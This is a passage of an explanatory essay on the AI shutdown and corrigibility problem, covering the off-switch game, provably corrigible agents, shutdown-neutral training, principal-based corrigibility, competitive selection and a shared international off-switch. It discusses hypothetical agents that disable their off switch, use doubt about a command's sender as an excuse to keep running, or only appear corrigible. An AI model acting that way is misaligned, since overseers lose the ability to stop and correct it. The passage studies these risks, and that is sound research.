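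A cleverer enemy could do more damage by stopping good actions and approving bad ones. In the original example, waiting would then be worth 6 − 10p, and it would stop being the better choice at p = 40% instead of 67%.

Designers could make the robot more uncertain about what the human wants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with exaggerated uncertainty produces less value for its user, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. However, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reports that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

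The incentive also depends on the designers having described human values well enough. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases in which a programming error removes the agent's reason to obey a shutdown command, just when the programmers would most need the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. Their robot can learn only from the person's decision, and one that could learn in other ways might disable the switch first, investigate, and then decide for itself.

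### Deference that does not depend on the odds

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) describes an agent with five separate goals in a fixed order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The goals' weights are so far apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer.

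In the original example, if 99% of the answers were hostile, waiting would be worth 0.06 and acting at once would still be worth 2. Nayebi's agent would wait anyway, because a difference of 1.94 in task value is too small to outweigh deference. The proof allows for humans who make mistakes.

An agent that accepts every shutdown order has no reason to disable its switch, so an enemy cannot provoke it into locking out its owner. But anyone who reaches the switch can stop the agent as often as they like, and an operator who loses too much to forged orders still has a reason to remove the shutdown link. If anything, unconditional deference makes a secure channel more important, since the agent no longer resists forged orders itself.

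Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent need not be beneficial. To guarantee that people do not lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human stops every action worse than shutting down, and that shutting down does no harm on average. An enemy who pressed the switch every time would satisfy the first assumption, which allows the human to stop good actions too. In that case, the guarantee is only that people end up no worse off on average. The guarantee would not cover an enemy who forged approvals for harmful actions, or a chemical plant where an abrupt stop releases something dangerous.

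An enemy might also rewrite the agent's goals. Nayebi proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes running. A procedure that could always predict whether such an agent will misbehave could also predict whether any program will finish, which is known to be impossible. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, so an operator could in principle test a suspect agent for a short job, but not for an indefinite deployment.

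The guarantees also rely on training the agent to measure things like honesty and side effects accurately. Nayebi notes that current measures work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, and that agents working for hours would need more.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when they shut down. Such an agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It might prefer earning its user $200 in a day to earning $100 in a day, but have no preference between either amount and any amount earned in a week. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random between the options.

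Thornley's agent would have no preference between a short run and a long one, and would not start to favor the long run however much more rewarding it became. An ordinary agent that was indifferent between the two would favor the long run after even a slight improvement. Thornley's agent would act roughly like a person who was certain that nothing they did could change their chance of dying at any moment, so it would not give up anything to delay shutdown or bring it forward. This holds even if its other goals are bad, which is an advantage over proposals that need the agent to understand what people want.

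In training, Cullen and colleagues reduce an agent's reward when it repeatedly chooses runs of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that agents trained this way in gridworlds, simple games played on a grid, became almost perfectly neutral about run length and were still almost as useful as possible. Cullen and colleagues have extended the method to language models, but success in a simple game is modest evidence of how an agent would behave on the open internet.

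Even if many stop orders were forged, a neutral agent would have no reason to disable its shutdown switch, because it would not sacrifice anything to run longer. For the same reason, it apparently would not use resources on its own initiative to keep an enemy from triggering the switch, so its operator would have to protect the switch. A neutral agent might also build agents that are not neutral, which would violate the inheritance requirement. But it would not sacrifice anything to hide this, so people would have a better chance of noticing.

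Thornley aims only for an agent that allows shutdown. Full corrigibility would also require the agent to accept changes to its goals and to repair its safety measures. The narrower aim is probably easier to achieve, but it would not make an agent report that someone had tampered with the switch.

### Whose order counts

If an agent accepts shutdown from anyone who reaches the switch, the people guarding the switch have to decide who may use it. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, instead define the agent's overriding goal as giving designated people, whom they call principals, the power to guide, correct and control it. Harms distinguishes principals from ordinary users, who can ask the agent for help but have no right to change it. Several people can jointly serve as the principal and act by consensus.

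Harms gives an example in which two men share control of an agent. One tells it to stop taking orders from the other, and it refuses. The first man then orders it to shut down so that he can alter it. It warns the other man and shuts down. Either man can stop the agent, but it will not help one of them take control away from the other.

A rule that lets an impostor pause an agent but not easily take control of it seems a sensible way to limit the damage from a stolen identity. False stops remain easy, though, so the rule suits an office assistant much better than a combat drone, since a pause may be all the enemy wants.

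Harms's agent also defaults to caution when it loses contact with its principal. If the principal dies or goes missing for a long time without explanation, the agent finishes any straightforward order and then becomes inactive. An enemy who could isolate the principal for long enough could therefore stop the agent without forging anything.

The agent also has to recognize its principal. Harms complained in 2024 that ChatGPT did not ask for proof when a user claimed to be the head of OpenAI. In the later *Agents of Chaos* tests, an impostor persuaded an agent to accept a shutdown order. Harms proposes having an agent identify its principal through several sensors, and releasing it only after it has withstood the strongest attacks testers can devise.

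But an agent that can reject impostors may also reject its real principal. It might misread the evidence or, if its training had gone wrong, use doubt about the sender as an excuse to keep running. Perez's proposal for a check that the agent cannot override avoids this, since the agent obeys any order that passes. Orders from a thief who had taken over the genuine controls would still pass, as would orders from a vendor acting under a lawful government demand. Harms leaves disputes within a group of principals to courts and other institutions.

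The most serious objection is that an obedient agent is dangerous if the wrong person controls it. If a principal ordered Harms's agent to build a biological weapon, it would check that the principal understood the consequences and then do it. Harms calls misuse probably the greatest flaw of the approach, and says the approach would fail without a wise and incorruptible principal. An enemy would therefore gain far more by taking over the principal's position than by forging a shutdown order.

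Harms has also found mistakes in the theory. The original version included a formula for the principal's power, which the agent would try to maximize. Harms later realized that an agent could score well on this formula by making the world as terrible as possible, and told readers to discard it. Harms had hoped that developers could correct a nearly corrigible agent in small steps, but now thinks this is harder than it seemed. Making the agent slightly more corrigible might require a very different design, and the warning signs might disappear before the underlying flaws did.

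### Whether competition would remove the disposition

A good design matters only if people use it, and Hendrycks argues that competition would erode human control. He reasons that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development because competition weakens safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. Selfish behavior here means behavior that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, even if some developers build unselfish ones.

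An agent told only not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one forbidden to break it, so it will sometimes win. An agent that is easy to deactivate is more likely to be deactivated than one built into a company's daily operations. AI generations can be extremely short, so small advantages could accumulate quickly. Hendrycks sees an early sign of this kind of selection in the shift from programs with explicit rules that people could inspect to neural networks that perform better but are harder to understand.

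The natural reply is that designers, buyers and lawmakers also decide which systems spread. Developers can refuse to build on a version that resists shutdown, buyers can insist on a stop function, and lawmakers can require one. One of Hendrycks's own examples, the web browser Internet Explorer, supports this reply. People abandoned it partly because it had a reputation for being vulnerable to attack, so competition rewarded security as well as speed.

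Some invented numbers show how these pressures might combine. Suppose buyers prefer systems that are easy to stop, so new installations increase the number of these systems by 20% a year, against 10% for systems that are hard to stop. Each year, people then shut down 5% of the easy ones and 1% of the hard ones. The number of easy systems grows by a factor of 1.20 × 0.95 = 1.14 a year, and the number of hard ones by 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089. The easy systems therefore multiply faster, even though they are five times as likely to be shut down.

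If enemies start abusing the switch and the yearly loss of easy-to-stop systems doubles to 10%, the growth factor of these systems falls to 1.08, slightly below that of hard-to-stop systems. Selection then favors the hard-to-stop systems, even though buyers like a stop function as much as before. Buyers would probably like it less after seeing the abuse, which would widen the gap.

So the replies challenge the premise that natural selection will dominate, but mostly don't address the premise about selfish behavior. They are strongest where buyers can tell a system that accepts shutdown from one that only seems to. Hendrycks points out that competition can reward systems for only appearing useful, and it could also reward them for only appearing corrigible. Buyers also mostly want a switch that they, not outsiders, can use, like the cable on a Ukrainian drone.

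Laws can protect outsiders' interests only where they apply. Hendrycks does not treat the outcome as inevitable, and recommends designing agents' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. Global coordination could also weaken the competition that drives selection, though Hendrycks says such coordination would have to be unprecedented.

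### A switch that binds every country

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, proposes one such form of coordination, a "symmetric international off-switch". Countries would share a means of shutting down AI systems in an emergency, and it would apply to every country's systems. A government would be less afraid of falling behind its rivals if their systems stopped at the same time as its own. Frankel hoped for a similar bargain over missile destruct links.

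The risk of a missed or wrongful shutdown depends heavily on how many countries must agree before the switch works. Suppose five countries share it. Each has a 90% chance of recognizing a real emergency and a 2% chance each year of wrongly ordering a shutdown, whether through error, malice or a break-in. The results below assume that the countries decide independently and that any wrong orders come at the same time.

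| Countries that must agree | Chance of shutdown in a real emergency | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| All five | 59% | Almost zero |

Requiring three votes looks far better than either extreme, but these numbers are again invented. Governments also do not decide independently, and allies might vote together against a rival. An intruder who broke into the shared system could bypass the vote. Collecting three approvals would also take time, which might be short in the emergencies the switch is meant for.

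If a shutdown switch applied to every country, one that relied heavily on AI in its army or economy would lose much more from a shutdown than one that did not. The less dependent country might be tempted to use the switch as a weapon. The more dependent one would have a strong reason to keep some systems out of the switch's reach, particularly military ones, and to suspect its rivals of doing the same. Inspectors would need a way to find those systems, and governments would be least willing to admit inspectors during a war.
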